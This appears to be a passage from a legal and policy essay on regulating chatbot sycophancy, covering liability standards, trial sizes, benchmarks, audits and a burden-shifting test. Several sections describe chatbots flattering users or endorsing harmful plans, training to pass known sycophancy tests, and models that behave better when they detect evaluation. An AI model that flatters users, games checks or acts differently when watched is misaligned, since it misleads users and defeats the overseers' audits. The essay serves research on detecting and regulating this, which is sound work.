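The argument also applies only when there has been a loss, so it gives no reason to punish a developer whose manipulation failed. Supporters can accept this, since the law often doesn't punish bad intentions that cause no harm, but a regulator may then have to wait until somebody gets hurt to act.

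### Measuring and reducing the harm

It would be unfair to hold developers responsible for effects they could neither detect nor change, but common effects are fairly easy to detect. The puzzle experiment took the typical participant about five minutes, and the researchers paid each participant $1.10, or about $600 in total. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford many such tests, and it can compare two versions of its chatbot directly.

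Developers can also make a chatbot less sycophantic. Naveed and Fain did so with only a system prompt that told the model to put accuracy before agreement. They then asked factual questions and repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The model's final answers were right 82% of the time with the prompt and 60% without it. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

But the same prompt, which made replies less sycophantic, produced no detectable improvement in users' emails. A developer could therefore make its chatbot much more candid, as a regulator asked, without changing its effects on users. This matters more if the chatbot is harming users through something the developer hasn't changed, such as a one-sided choice of facts, than if there was little harm to begin with.

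Developers have much less control over rare harms. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, for example, models gave dangerous advice to a few simulated users, and standard tests mostly missed it. It is harder to argue that a company should be fully responsible for these harms because it could have measured them. A better argument, often used to support strict liability (liability without fault), is that the company profits from the product and can spread the cost of injuries across all its users.

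### Agents without intentions

Courts can't look for an intention in the chatbot itself, because current AI systems don't have intentions the way people do. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that many laws make liability depend on a state of mind. Applied literally, such laws could leave people harmed by an AI system without a remedy.

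Ayres and Balkin propose treating AI systems as risky agents that act on behalf of people and companies. Courts would hold those people and companies to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability. They give the example of defamation. In the United States, a public official who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That rule exists so that people aren't afraid to discuss public affairs. A program can't be afraid, so Ayres and Balkin compare it to a defective product rather than a careless journalist.

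This argument is persuasive about the chatbot, but an intent standard for sycophancy would concern the developer's intent, not the model's. The argument is strongest where flattery emerged from training without anyone seeking it, because then no one's intent explains the harm. Even if a program can't be deterred from speaking, the company that trains it can be, and may respond to the threat of liability by making the program say less.

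*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes a related proposal about honesty. It recommends policing "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the AI system could feasibly have recognized this. Lies are harder to police because a lie requires a speaker who believes the statement is false, and it is hard to establish what an AI system believes. A chatbot's assurance that boiling removes lead from water would clearly count as a negligent falsehood, without proof that the chatbot or its developer knew it was false.

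Both proposals give good reasons not to require intent but little reason to require harm. A negligent falsehood is wrong because of what the statement says and what the system could have known, so a rule against it is an output standard. Ayres and Balkin's duty of reasonable care depends on how the company handles a risk, and a regulator could enforce it before anyone is injured. Either proposal supports an effect standard only if one also accepts that sycophancy is worth regulating because it harms users.

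A ban on negligent falsehoods would also miss much of the harm in the experiments. "You did what was right for you" is hardly a factual claim, and the sequences that misled people in the number puzzle were all valid examples of the rule.

### Users who want agreement

Many people like being agreed with, and it isn't obvious that the law should prevent it. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. An adult who wants encouragement the night before a marathon can reasonably object if a regulator insists that she get a balanced view of her chances.

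This preference has limits. Naveed and Fain found that people rated the candid chatbot 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, on a five-point scale, and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. But they didn't rate the extremely sycophantic chatbot any higher than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found extra sycophancy slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Today's chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most people want.

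Choice is also a weaker excuse when people don't know what they are choosing. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues report that people often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". The 500 people who chose between three chatbots saw no labels, and those who picked the sycophantic one tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. They may well have thought they were getting both sympathy and sound judgment.

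An effect standard could reasonably treat informed choice as a defence. Someone who switches on a clearly labelled "cheerleader" setting has asked for one-sided encouragement, and the developer shouldn't be liable if she enjoys it and exercises too hard. The defence would be weaker if the user were a child or too ill to judge what the setting was doing to them.

It also can't cover other people. When a chatbot tells a man that he had every right to read his girlfriend's messages, he may be happy with the answer, but his girlfriend, who never chose the chatbot, doesn't get an apology.

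### Cold and contrarian chatbots

Liability for effects could lead developers to make chatbots too discouraging. Suppose a chatbot is 80% sure that a user's business plan is sound. The company pays $10,000 if the chatbot wrongly encourages her, but nothing if it wrongly discourages her. Encouragement then costs the company $2,000 on average, so the cheapest policy is to discourage everyone, including the four in five people whose plans are sound.

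Naveed and Fain's study gives some evidence of what such a chatbot would be like to use. They told their candid chatbot to be respectful, but people still found it less respectful than the others. People's confidence in their own opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary chatbot, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weaker. Lower confidence is useful only if people had been too confident before, and nobody can tell whether they had, because there is no correct answer about the four-day week.

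But a chatbot can be candid and still be warm. In the experiments on quarrels, a warm tone made no difference to how right people felt, so a developer could probably keep the warmth and remove the unearned approval. Rehani and colleagues found that perceived sycophancy has three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Excitement was associated with favourable views of the chatbot, and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones. Users might therefore still like a chatbot that was excited about Maya's plants but doubtful about her sales forecast. However, perceived sycophancy is linked to perceived empathy, so developers may find the two hard to separate.

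In one respect, an effect standard is less likely than a ban on flattering words to produce cold replies, because it doesn't penalize the developer of a tutor that tells a struggling child "Great work" if the praise does no harm. But it could still encourage coldness if it counted only the harm done by agreement. In the business plan example, if wrongly discouraging a user also cost the company $5,000, discouragement would cost $4,000 on average, and encouragement would again be cheaper.

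Lawsuits are unlikely to create that balance, because people who never start a good business rarely learn what they lost and so don't sue. A regulator that compares whole groups of users could count those losses too.

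## How an effect standard could be proven, gamed and audited

A regulator comparing groups of users has to show that the chatbot flatters people and that the flattery changes what they believe or do. A court deciding Maya's case also has to find that the flattery harmed her. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

| Claim | Most useful evidence | What remains open |
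|---|---|---|
| The chatbot flatters people. | Benchmarks show how it answers set questions. Usage logs show how often real users receive flattery. | Whether the flattery affects anyone |
| Flattery changes users in general. | Randomized trials | Whether it changed a particular person |
| Flattery harmed this user. | Her transcripts, messages and witnesses, read alongside the trials | How many other people it harmed |

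Investigators need a randomized trial even when they have usage logs, because a correlation in the logs may not be causal. Suppose a company's logs show that people whose business plans the chatbot praises resign from their jobs twice as often as people whose plans it criticizes. The praise may have caused the resignations, but people who have already decided to resign may also describe their plans more enthusiastically and so attract more praise. Randomly assigning users to two versions of the chatbot removes this problem, because people who had already decided to resign are spread across both groups.

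### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually plan a trial to have 5% significance and 80% power. If there is no real difference between two versions, the trial has a 5% chance of reporting one anyway. If there is a real difference of the expected size, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. For an outcome on a scale, such as confidence in a plan, the number of people needed in each group (or "arm") is roughly:

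n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The expected difference, d, is in standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann found effects on decisions of about 0.2. For a difference of 0.2, n is 2 × 7.85 / 0.04, or about 390 people per arm, which a university can afford.

For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the formula uses the rates in the two arms, p and q:

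n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

If flattery raised the yearly rate of a severe harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000, n would be about 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.00000001, or roughly 235,000 people per arm. Even with 470,000 people in total, the researchers would expect only about 24 cases in one arm and 47 in the other.

Smaller increases are much harder to detect. In the earlier illustration, sycophancy raised the yearly rate of psychotic illness by 5%, from 2 to 2.1 in 10,000. A trial would need about 32 million people per arm to detect that.

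A small trial that finds no severe harm offers little reassurance. If none of 1,364 people fell ill, the true rate could still be as high as about 22 in 10,000 (by a standard rule, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of people). Among a billion users, an increase of even 1 in 10,000 would mean 100,000 extra cases.

Only the largest developers have enough users for such a trial. Their A/B tests generally measure whether people come back, not whether they become ill. A follow-up survey could help, but if one person in ten answered, the developer would have to invite 2.35 million people per arm. People who had become seriously ill might also be the least likely to reply.

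Ethically, a company also shouldn't keep giving people a version it suspects of harming them just to count the cases. A staged release partly avoids this. The company gives a less sycophantic version to a random half of its users first and to everyone else a few months later, so nobody receives more flattery than before.

A law that required a statistically significant rise in suicides or psychosis would therefore almost never apply, even to a dangerous chatbot. Milder effects that could serve as warning signs are much easier to test. For example, researchers could test whether reading a reply that approves of stopping a medicine makes people more willing to stop, asking about an imagined patient rather than their own treatment. Such a study would need hundreds of people instead of hundreds of thousands, but researchers would still have to argue that willingness leads to harm.

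### Whether flattery harmed one person

Even a large, well-run trial might not help Maya win damages. Suppose 8% of participants with plans like hers resign after a candid reply and 12% after a flattering one. For every 12 people who resign after flattery, about 8 would have resigned anyway. Without other evidence, the chance that flattery caused Maya's resignation is about one in three, but an American civil court normally requires more than one in two.

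In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, some American courts have treated a doubling of risk as the dividing line for proving causation, because if a risk doubles, half of the exposed people who were harmed would have been harmed anyway.

Evidence about an individual can raise or lower the odds. Maya's case would be much stronger if she had told her sister on Monday that she was staying, asked the chatbot on Thursday to settle the matter, and resigned within the hour. It would be very weak if her laptop held a resignation letter from the week before.

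A regulator can win a case over flattery even when individual users can't. Suppose 10,000 people receive the flattering reply and 1,200 of them resign, about 400 because of the flattery. It may be impossible to tell which 400, so all 1,200 could lose their own lawsuits, but a regulator could still base a penalty on the 400 extra resignations.

### Why benchmark scores are weak stand-ins

A regulator might want to use benchmarks instead of trials because they are much cheaper, but most benchmarks leave out the user. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the common ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none directly measured how people perceived the replies. Only one paper in their sample used human raters, and those raters judged the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues suggest that researchers who don't involve people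 should call what they measure "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" instead.

They also point out that asking a model "Are you sure?" can't show whether it changes its answer to please the user or because its answers are unstable anyway.

This criticism applies less to the field now, because researchers have since run several large user studies and built a scale for perceived sycophancy. Perception isn't the same as effect either, since users can ignore a chatbot they find obsequious or go bankrupt following the advice of one they find objective.

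*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* shows what a careful benchmark can measure. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, and kept the choices on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then they started a new conversation in which the user stated the opposite preference without giving a reason, and counted how often the verdict flipped. The flip rate ranged from about 5% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 56% for Mistral 7B, a small open model. The flip rate was 39% for choices about education and 13% for health.

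Repeating the neutral question first helps separate flattery from instability. But the benchmark doesn't measure harm, even though the title calls the behaviour harmful. The researchers chose topics with two defensible sides and no correct answer. If a parent says she would like to try something with her child's schooling and the model becomes more favourable to the idea, she may come to no harm.

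Naveed and Fain tested the link between benchmarks and users most directly, because they tested the same four versions of a chatbot on benchmarks and with users. On the benchmarks, the candid version ended with the right answer 82% of the time under repeated pressure, compared with 9% for the most sycophantic version. Users liked the candid version less, and it lowered their confidence more often than the ordinary version did. But Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between versions in the quality of users' emails or in how often users changed their opinions (36% to 39% of discussions).

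"No significant difference" can mean that a study was too small. By the first formula, a study with about 50 people per version has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The estimates for the emails are fairly precise, though. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the candid one changed the quality of the final email by an estimated −0.13 to +0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 5, so a large effect is unlikely.

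The benchmarks and the user studies also covered different tasks. Nobody in the user studies was defending a false answer, so a chatbot that gives in on facts could still harm people on tasks that depend on them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, suggests that this happens. The researchers asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with a chatbot told to be sycophantic. The students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

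Yet the two chatbots scored almost the same on a test of college computer science, 80% and 82%. The difference appeared when students asked questions based on a mistake, such as how to fix a problem the program didn't have. The sycophantic chatbot tended to help them solve the wrong problem.

There can therefore be a large gap on one benchmark but no detectable effect on emails, and a negligible gap on another but a large effect on debugging. A benchmark score is good evidence that a chatbot flatters people in a certain way. To treat it as evidence of harm, a regulator would first need a trial showing that the score predicts harm in the same kind of task.

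### What users notice

Regulators often find problems through complaints, but a user has to notice flattery to complain about it. At the end of the *Invisible Saboteurs* study, the researchers asked the students whether the two chatbots had differed. Only seven of the 24 described a difference related to sycophancy. Five noticed something else, such as formatting or tone, and 12 noticed no difference. Some blamed themselves, including one student who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot and thought they had asked it uninformed questions.

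With so few participants, the true share who notice could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 51%. The students also used each chatbot for only 10 to 15 minutes, and people might notice more over months. But the students used two versions in a row and could compare them, an advantage ordinary users lack.

People on the Reddit forum that Noshin and colleagues studied had found ways to check for sycophancy. Some proposed deliberately bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, pretended to be somebody else, or put the same question to another company's chatbot. Others caught it contradicting itself when they rephrased a question. These methods take effort and a reason to be suspicious. Several also work best on subjects the user already understands, which limits their value to the people who most need protection, because those people are asking about things they don't understand.

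Complaints will also over-represent the less harmful kinds of flattery. Replies that opened with words like "Beautiful" irritated many forum users, but such openings do little damage beyond wasting time. By a rough keyword count, only about 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, and only 0.26% of users worried about an inflated sense of self.

If a chatbot gushes at 10 million people without harming any of them, and one in 10,000 complains, the regulator receives 1,000 complaints. Another chatbot might cost 10,000 people money by quietly confirming their mistakes. If 29% of them notice, as in the student experiment, and one in 20 of those complains, the regulator receives 145 complaints. It would probably investigate the gushing chatbot first.

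Complaints can still reveal a sudden, obvious change in a chatbot, like the one in ChatGPT in April 2025. Auditors can also turn examples from complaints into tests. But a small number of complaints shouldn't count as a defence, especially since, in one experiment, more than half of the people who tried three chatbots chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

### How a developer could pass without improving

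The easiest way to cheat on a known test is to train for it. If the official test challenges every right answer with "Are you sure?", a developer can train on thousands of conversations that contain the phrase. The chatbot may then stand by its answer that 17 times 24 is 408 when asked "Are you sure?" but give in when a user writes, "My teacher got 398." The training may instead reduce sycophancy in general, in which case it isn't cheating. An auditor can check by rewording the challenge. If the chatbot gives in to 4% of the published challenges and 20% of the reworded ones, it has mostly learned to resist the published wording.

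A developer can also replace praise with selective omission. Asked about the houseplant business, a chatbot might mention that start-up costs are low, that many people like plants, and that subscriptions provide steady income. These points could all be true without being praise, but the reply leaves out that Maya's nine subscribers are her friends and that she needs 400.

The experiments on political opinions and number puzzles suggest that omitting facts could do as much damage as praise. An auditor can detect omissions by listing in advance the facts that a candid adviser would mention and counting how many are missing. Anthropic counts "important omissions" in its own tests, but separately from sycophancy, which it defines as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". A regulator that looked only at the sycophancy score would reward a developer for replacing sycophancy with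 omissions.

A developer could also game the standard by choosing a favorable baseline. On one of Naveed and Fain's benchmarks, where 50% would be neutral, the ordinary chatbot agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time and the candid version 55%. A developer whose new model agrees 75% of the time could report an increase of three points over the ordinary chatbot instead of 20 points over the candid version.

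Comparing each release only with the one before it has a similar flaw. If a regulator tolerates an increase of two points per release, ten releases can add 20 points without a violation. The regulator could prevent this by comparing every release with a fixed reference version.

Averages can hide harm to vulnerable users. Suppose version A encourages a dangerous plan in 10% of the conversations where a user proposes one. Version B does so in only 5% of these conversations with most users, but in 90% with the 2% of users who respond most positively to encouragement. Version B looks safer because its average is 6.7%, but it is far more dangerous for the people most at risk. Williams and colleagues found that training on user feedback can produce this pattern and that standard tests mostly miss it.

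Reporting results separately for vulnerable users would help, but it makes trials larger. If these users are 2% of all users, researchers would have to recruit 39,000 people in total at random to get 390 vulnerable users in each arm. Recruiting them directly, for example through clinics, would be cheaper, but it requires safeguards and someone able to step in if a conversation goes badly.

Finally, a chatbot may behave better when it detects a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites its findings on the model's awareness of being tested as one reason why an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. If a model is more candid when a conversation looks like a test, its scores will understate how much it flatters real users.

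### The Volkswagen comparison

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that could recognize a laboratory emissions test. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test but emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by using portable equipment to measure emissions from ordinary cars as they were driven.

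The Volkswagen case is a good argument for measuring chatbots in ordinary use. The company's software could detect the official emissions test because the test followed a fixed, public routine that no normal driver would follow. A sycophancy test made of famous puzzles and stock challenges is just as easy to recognize.

But the comparison with Volkswagen fails on intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to deceive regulators, so the software was itself strong evidence of intent. A language model can learn to recognize tests during training even if nobody at the company wanted it to. That difference could decide the case under an intent standard, but under an effect standard the developer would be responsible for what happened to users either way.

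Nitrogen oxides are also easier to measure than flattery. Instruments record them in grams, the law sets a limit, and the harm doesn't depend on who is driving. But two auditors can disagree about whether "Great work" was excessive, and the same words can encourage one student and mislead another.

Auditors also have less access to chatbots in ordinary use than to cars. Anyone can buy a car and drive it with an instrument in the boot, but a chatbot subscription only shows an auditor how the chatbot treats the auditor. To see how it treats other people, the auditor needs their private conversations, which the developer holds. The developer can also change the chatbot overnight, so auditors need a record of which version they tested.

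### Four ways to audit outcomes

**Held-out tests** use questions that the auditor keeps secret from the developer. They are the cheapest option, since a few thousand questions can be enough to compare two versions of a chatbot. The main expense is writing new questions. A chatbot normally runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can save every question it receives, and auditors have to either retire questions after use or run the test on a sealed copy of the model. Even a perfect held-out test shares a weakness with every other benchmark, because it measures only replies.

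**Long simulated conversations** can find problems that a single question misses, such as a chatbot that doubts a theory on the first day and endorses it on the tenth. One model plays the user and another scores the result. This takes more computing time, but it puts no real person at risk. The auditor can make the conversations deliberately difficult. For example, OpenAI has described tests that begin with very long conversations containing bad replies from older models, to see whether the new model continues the pattern.

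The results can't show how common a problem is. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such tests don't represent average use, because the company built them around cases its models handled badly. Simulated users also can't suffer real harm, such as losing their savings. If the model playing the user gives in too easily or never pushes back, the results will reflect that model's behavior more than people's.

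**Trials with consenting users** are the only method of the four that directly measures whether flattery changes people. At the $20 an hour that Naveed and Fain offered, paying 780 people for half an hour each would cost about $7,800, plus the researchers' time. A trial lasting several months would cost far more, and people would drop out.

Short trials can miss effects that build up slowly. OpenAI explained its April 2025 update partly by saying that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time" (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*). Volunteers may also differ from the people most at risk, since researchers usually exclude anyone in a crisis.

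**Privacy-protected log sampling** lets an auditor check real conversations for signs of sycophancy without reading most of them. The auditor's software runs on the developer's computers, checks a random sample, and releases only totals. Developers already do something similar themselves. According to a company post reproduced by PulseAugur, a news feed, Anthropic examined 1 million conversations to see where its chatbot Claude became sycophantic, and used the findings to train two later models.

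When a problem is rare, the software's false alarms can far outnumber the real cases it finds. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains dangerous encouragement, so a sample of a million has 100 such conversations. If the software catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 80 real cases and about 10,000 false alarms. Somebody then has to read thousands of private conversations, or a second program has to sort them.

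Current detectors are probably worse than that. Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognize flipped verdicts from the reply alone. The best type of detector scored a flipped reply above an unflipped one about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors usually did worse on models from companies they hadn't trained on, and they barely beat guessing on one recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. An auditor who could also scan the user's messages should do better, because whether "Yes, go ahead" is sycophantic depends on the question.

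Privacy protection can also hide problems from an audit. If the software withholds any total based on fewer than 50 people so that nobody can identify them, a problem that affects 30 people will not appear in the report. Logs also end when the user closes the app, so they may show that Maya received praise on Thursday but not whether she resigned the next day.

The methods work better together. An auditor might use logs to find the topics on which a chatbot flatters people most, then run a trial on those topics and write held-out tests that predict the trial's results. Later releases would need only the tests, though the auditor would run a new trial every year or so to check that the tests still predict trial results.

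### What developers report, and who can check it

Developers already publish some sycophancy results, mostly in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less sycophantic overall than its predecessors. The evidence comes from about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, based on roughly 2,100 scenarios. An older Claude model, Mythos 5, scored the results. Mythos 5 and a variant of it also played the investigator.

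Anthropic says that these scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on which scenarios it chose. The result is therefore evidence that sycophancy has fallen, but not that it is rare. Anthropic also lists other limitations, including unrealistic scenarios, limited coverage of very long conversations, and few non-English conversations.

Rare behaviours are also hard to measure. Anthropic had a Claude model review a draft of this part of the card, and the review noted thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. The company replied that no feasible number of sessions could characterize them well. For example, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has about a 66% chance of not appearing in any of 4,100.

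A chatbot whose sycophancy score falls can also become colder. The same card reports that the new model was less warm than Mythos 5 and more often discouraging or moralizing. In June, Anthropic had reported that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, was markedly less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies. It's useful that the company publishes both scores, since a regulator that saw only the sycophancy score might mistake a colder model for a better one.

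OpenAI has published figures from real use, though the ones available for sycophancy are older. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a fall for GPT-5 in 2025 of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These percentages don't show how much sycophancy remains unless the starting rate is known. If 10% of conversations had been sycophantic, a 69% fall would leave about 3%, or 30 million in every billion. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores on a fixed set of test questions, which fell from 14.5 for GPT-4o to 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model.

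Outsiders can check some of this by sending questions to a public chatbot, as Jiang and colleagues did with eight commercial models. But they can't reproduce Anthropic's scores without its full list of scenarios and the instructions it gave the judge, and only OpenAI can count sycophantic replies in its users' conversations. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations in-house, although it used external testers for some risks.

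Other reviewers work from the documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared an earlier Anthropic card with OpenAI's and Google's for transparency and verifiability, but did not test the models. This kind of review can show that a company left out its baseline or changed its definition of sycophancy, but not that its score is wrong.

Even a fully verified score would measure only what the chatbot wrote. To learn how the chatbot affects users, a regulator could choose its own judge model and secret scenarios, run them on the developer's computers, and then recruit consenting users for a trial on the topics with the worst scores.

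## A burden-shifting test for sycophancy

A regulator with good measurements still has to know how much it must prove before a developer has to answer. Discrimination law has two three-step orders of proof, one for intent and one for impact. A legislature could adapt both to chatbot developers:

| Step | Intent version | Impact version |
|---|---|---|
| First | The regulator proves circumstances suggesting that the developer pursued engagement through flattery. | The regulator proves that an identified design choice makes the chatbot more sycophantic and harms users. |
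| Second | The developer produces evidence of another reason for its choice. | The developer persuades the court that the choice is necessary to a legitimate purpose. |
| Third | The regulator persuades the court that this reason is a pretext. | The regulator persuades the court that a less sycophantic alternative would serve the purpose about as well. |

### The intent version

The first step should rule out the most common innocent explanations, as it does in a hiring case. A prima facie case against a developer might consist of four facts:

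1. The developer rewarded engagement, or used it to choose which version to release.
2. It had evidence that flattery increased engagement.
3. The chatbot became more sycophantic after the choice.
4. The quality of its answers did not improve by a similar amount.

If sycophancy rose after the choice, it is less likely that the chatbot simply picked up the behaviour in pre-training. If the quality of its answers stayed the same, it is also less likely that people kept using the chatbot because its answers had improved.

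Suppose the developer of Maya's chatbot rewarded replies that brought users back the next day, after an experiment had shown that praise brought them back. The share of weak business plans that the chatbot praised then rose from 25% to 40%, while its accuracy didn't change. That should be enough to require the developer to respond. It might say that it regarded returning users as a sign of useful advice. At this step it only has to produce some evidence of that reason, such as a product manager's testimony.

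To show pretext, the regulator can check whether the developer acted as if it believed its stated reason. A company that wanted useful advice would probably have measured whether the advice was useful. If managers rejected a version that gave better advice because fewer users came back to it, the stated reason looks false. The court could still find for the developer if it decided that the real motive was something else, such as a rush to match a competitor's release.

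This framework works poorly when a developer had mixed motives, such as wanting both better replies and longer sessions. A statute could address this by borrowing the rule Congress adopted for employment discrimination in 1991. The regulator would then only have to show that engagement through flattery was one motivating factor.

A statute would also have to specify whose intent counts. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, lists several candidates, including the people whose decisions make up an AI system's training data, the developers who build and test the system, and its users. With chatbots, the most likely confusion is between two companies. A start-up might build a companion app on another company's model and write a system prompt telling the model never to discourage anyone. The start-up would have intended the flattery, and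 the model's developer might know nothing about it. The defendant should be whichever company made the choice the regulator is challenging.

Intent claims about algorithms can fail early in a case. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, published by a civil-rights organization, describes a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software and got none of them. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because there was too little sign of intent, but let his impact claims continue.

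### The impact version

A regulator using the impact version has to name the design choice that causes the problem, which is fairly easy with some algorithms. The same civil-rights publication describes SafeRent, whose software scored prospective tenants without properly counting housing vouchers, which paid about 73% of the rent for those who had them. The plaintiffs could name the flaw and the remedy, which was to count the vouchers.

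A chatbot's flattery rarely has such a clear source, but research can narrow the possibilities. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families, taken at different stages of training. Models with only pre-training seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with later training did. A developer therefore can't easily blame this form of sycophancy on text from the internet.

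"Later training" still covers many choices, from the example answers to the rewards. A regulator could isolate the effect of one choice by having the developer retrain the model without it. If the choices can't be separated, a statute could let the regulator challenge the whole process as one practice, as employment law does.

The regulator also has to prove harm, and a benchmark score isn't enough. In Maya's case, the regulator might show that the next-day reward raised praise of weak plans from 25% to 40%, then present a trial in which 12% of people with such plans resigned after praise and 8% after a candid reply. The developer would then have to persuade the court that it needed the reward. That burden is fair because the developer knows why it chose the reward and can test what happens without it.

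### Whether engagement is a legitimate purpose

The simplest justification a developer could give is that the reward keeps people using its product. Businesses have to keep their customers, and newspapers, television channels and games lawfully compete for attention. People also return to chatbots that help them, so engagement partly measures usefulness.

But if engagement counts without any limit, the developer would win just by showing that flattery makes people stay longer. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* reports a similar worry about hiring software, citing the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz. They argue that companies will have little trouble showing business necessity, because a practice that helps an algorithm predict its programmed target will seem necessary to that target.

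Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a way out of this circle for discrimination cases. They argue that courts should make a company justify its own definition of good performance instead of deferring to it. They give examples of regulators and courts accepting that a company may lose money. When the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau challenged the lending policies of Honda's and Toyota's finance companies, it named three alternatives that would each have cost the lenders interest revenue. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, an appeals court held that avoiding extra administrative expense doesn't justify an otherwise unlawful employment practice.

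For chatbots, a reasonable compromise is to accept engagement as a legitimate purpose only when people return for something other than the flattery. In practice, this means measuring usefulness without counting retention. Suppose 50% of users return to version A of a chatbot the following week, and 46% return to version B, which flatters less. B is four points worse on retention, but it may be just as good at giving people the help they came for. The difference may come from users who returned to A only for the praise.

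Entertainment is a harder case because enjoyment is the product on an app like Chai's, and engagement is an obvious way to measure it. The developer could instead ask users a week later whether the time was well spent. Their answers would be imperfect but would help distinguish a good story from a habit that people regret.

The 42 attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 did not treat growth as illegitimate either. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they asked companies to tie the performance measures of staff and leaders to safety outcomes, "instead of just user growth or revenue".

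### When another version defeats the defence

Suppose the developer has shown that its design choice serves a legitimate purpose. The regulator can still win by pointing to a less sycophantic alternative. Let S be the percentage of harmful plans that a version endorses, and U its usefulness, the percentage of ordinary requests that it handles well. If the developer released version A, version B defeats its defence when both of these conditions hold:

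- S(A) − S(B) ≥ m, so B is less sycophantic by at least the margin m.
- U(B) ≥ U(A) − t, so B's usefulness is no more than the tolerance t below A's.

Here are three versions with invented scores:

| Version | Harmful plans endorsed | Usefulness | Reduction in endorsements from A | Usefulness lost from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (released) | 40% | 80 | | |
| B | 22% | 79 | 18 points | 1 point |
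| C | 10% | 68 | 30 points | 12 points |

With a margin of five points, the verdict depends on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Versions that defeat the defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | None | The developer wins. |
| 2 points | B | The developer loses. |
| 12 points | B and C | The developer loses. |

With no tolerance, the developer can keep A even though B would nearly halve endorsements of harmful plans and be one point less useful. The developer could also keep A if the margin were 20 points and the tolerance two, because B reduces those endorsements by only 18 points.

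A large tolerance can make a developer liable after it improves its chatbot. If the tolerance is 11 points, C can't defeat A, because C would need a usefulness of 69 and has 68. But if the developer replaces A with B, C needs only 68, and it endorses harmful plans 12 points less often than B, so the developer is now liable for not using C. Measuring every loss from the same fixed score, such as A's 80, would prevent this and stop small losses from adding up over several releases.

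### The dispute over Upstart's tolerance

Upstart's lending platform uses machine learning to predict whether borrowers will repay. In December 2020, the company agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports that the model approved Black applicants at lower rates and that the monitor found a probably viable alternative with a smaller gap. But the two sides never agreed on how much accuracy an alternative could lose.

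The monitor estimated the likely range of the existing model's performance and would accept any alternative that performed within it. Upstart instead measured the difference between the two models directly. The chatbot example shows why the choice of method matters.

Suppose an auditor gives A and B the same 1,600 requests. A handles 1,280 of them well (80%) and B handles 1,264 (79%). A's score is uncertain by about two points in either direction, so B's score is well within A's range. But suppose the two versions differ on only 40 requests, with A alone succeeding on 28 and B alone on 12. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so B is almost certainly a little worse. B would pass under the monitor's approach and might fail under Upstart's, even though both calculations are correct.

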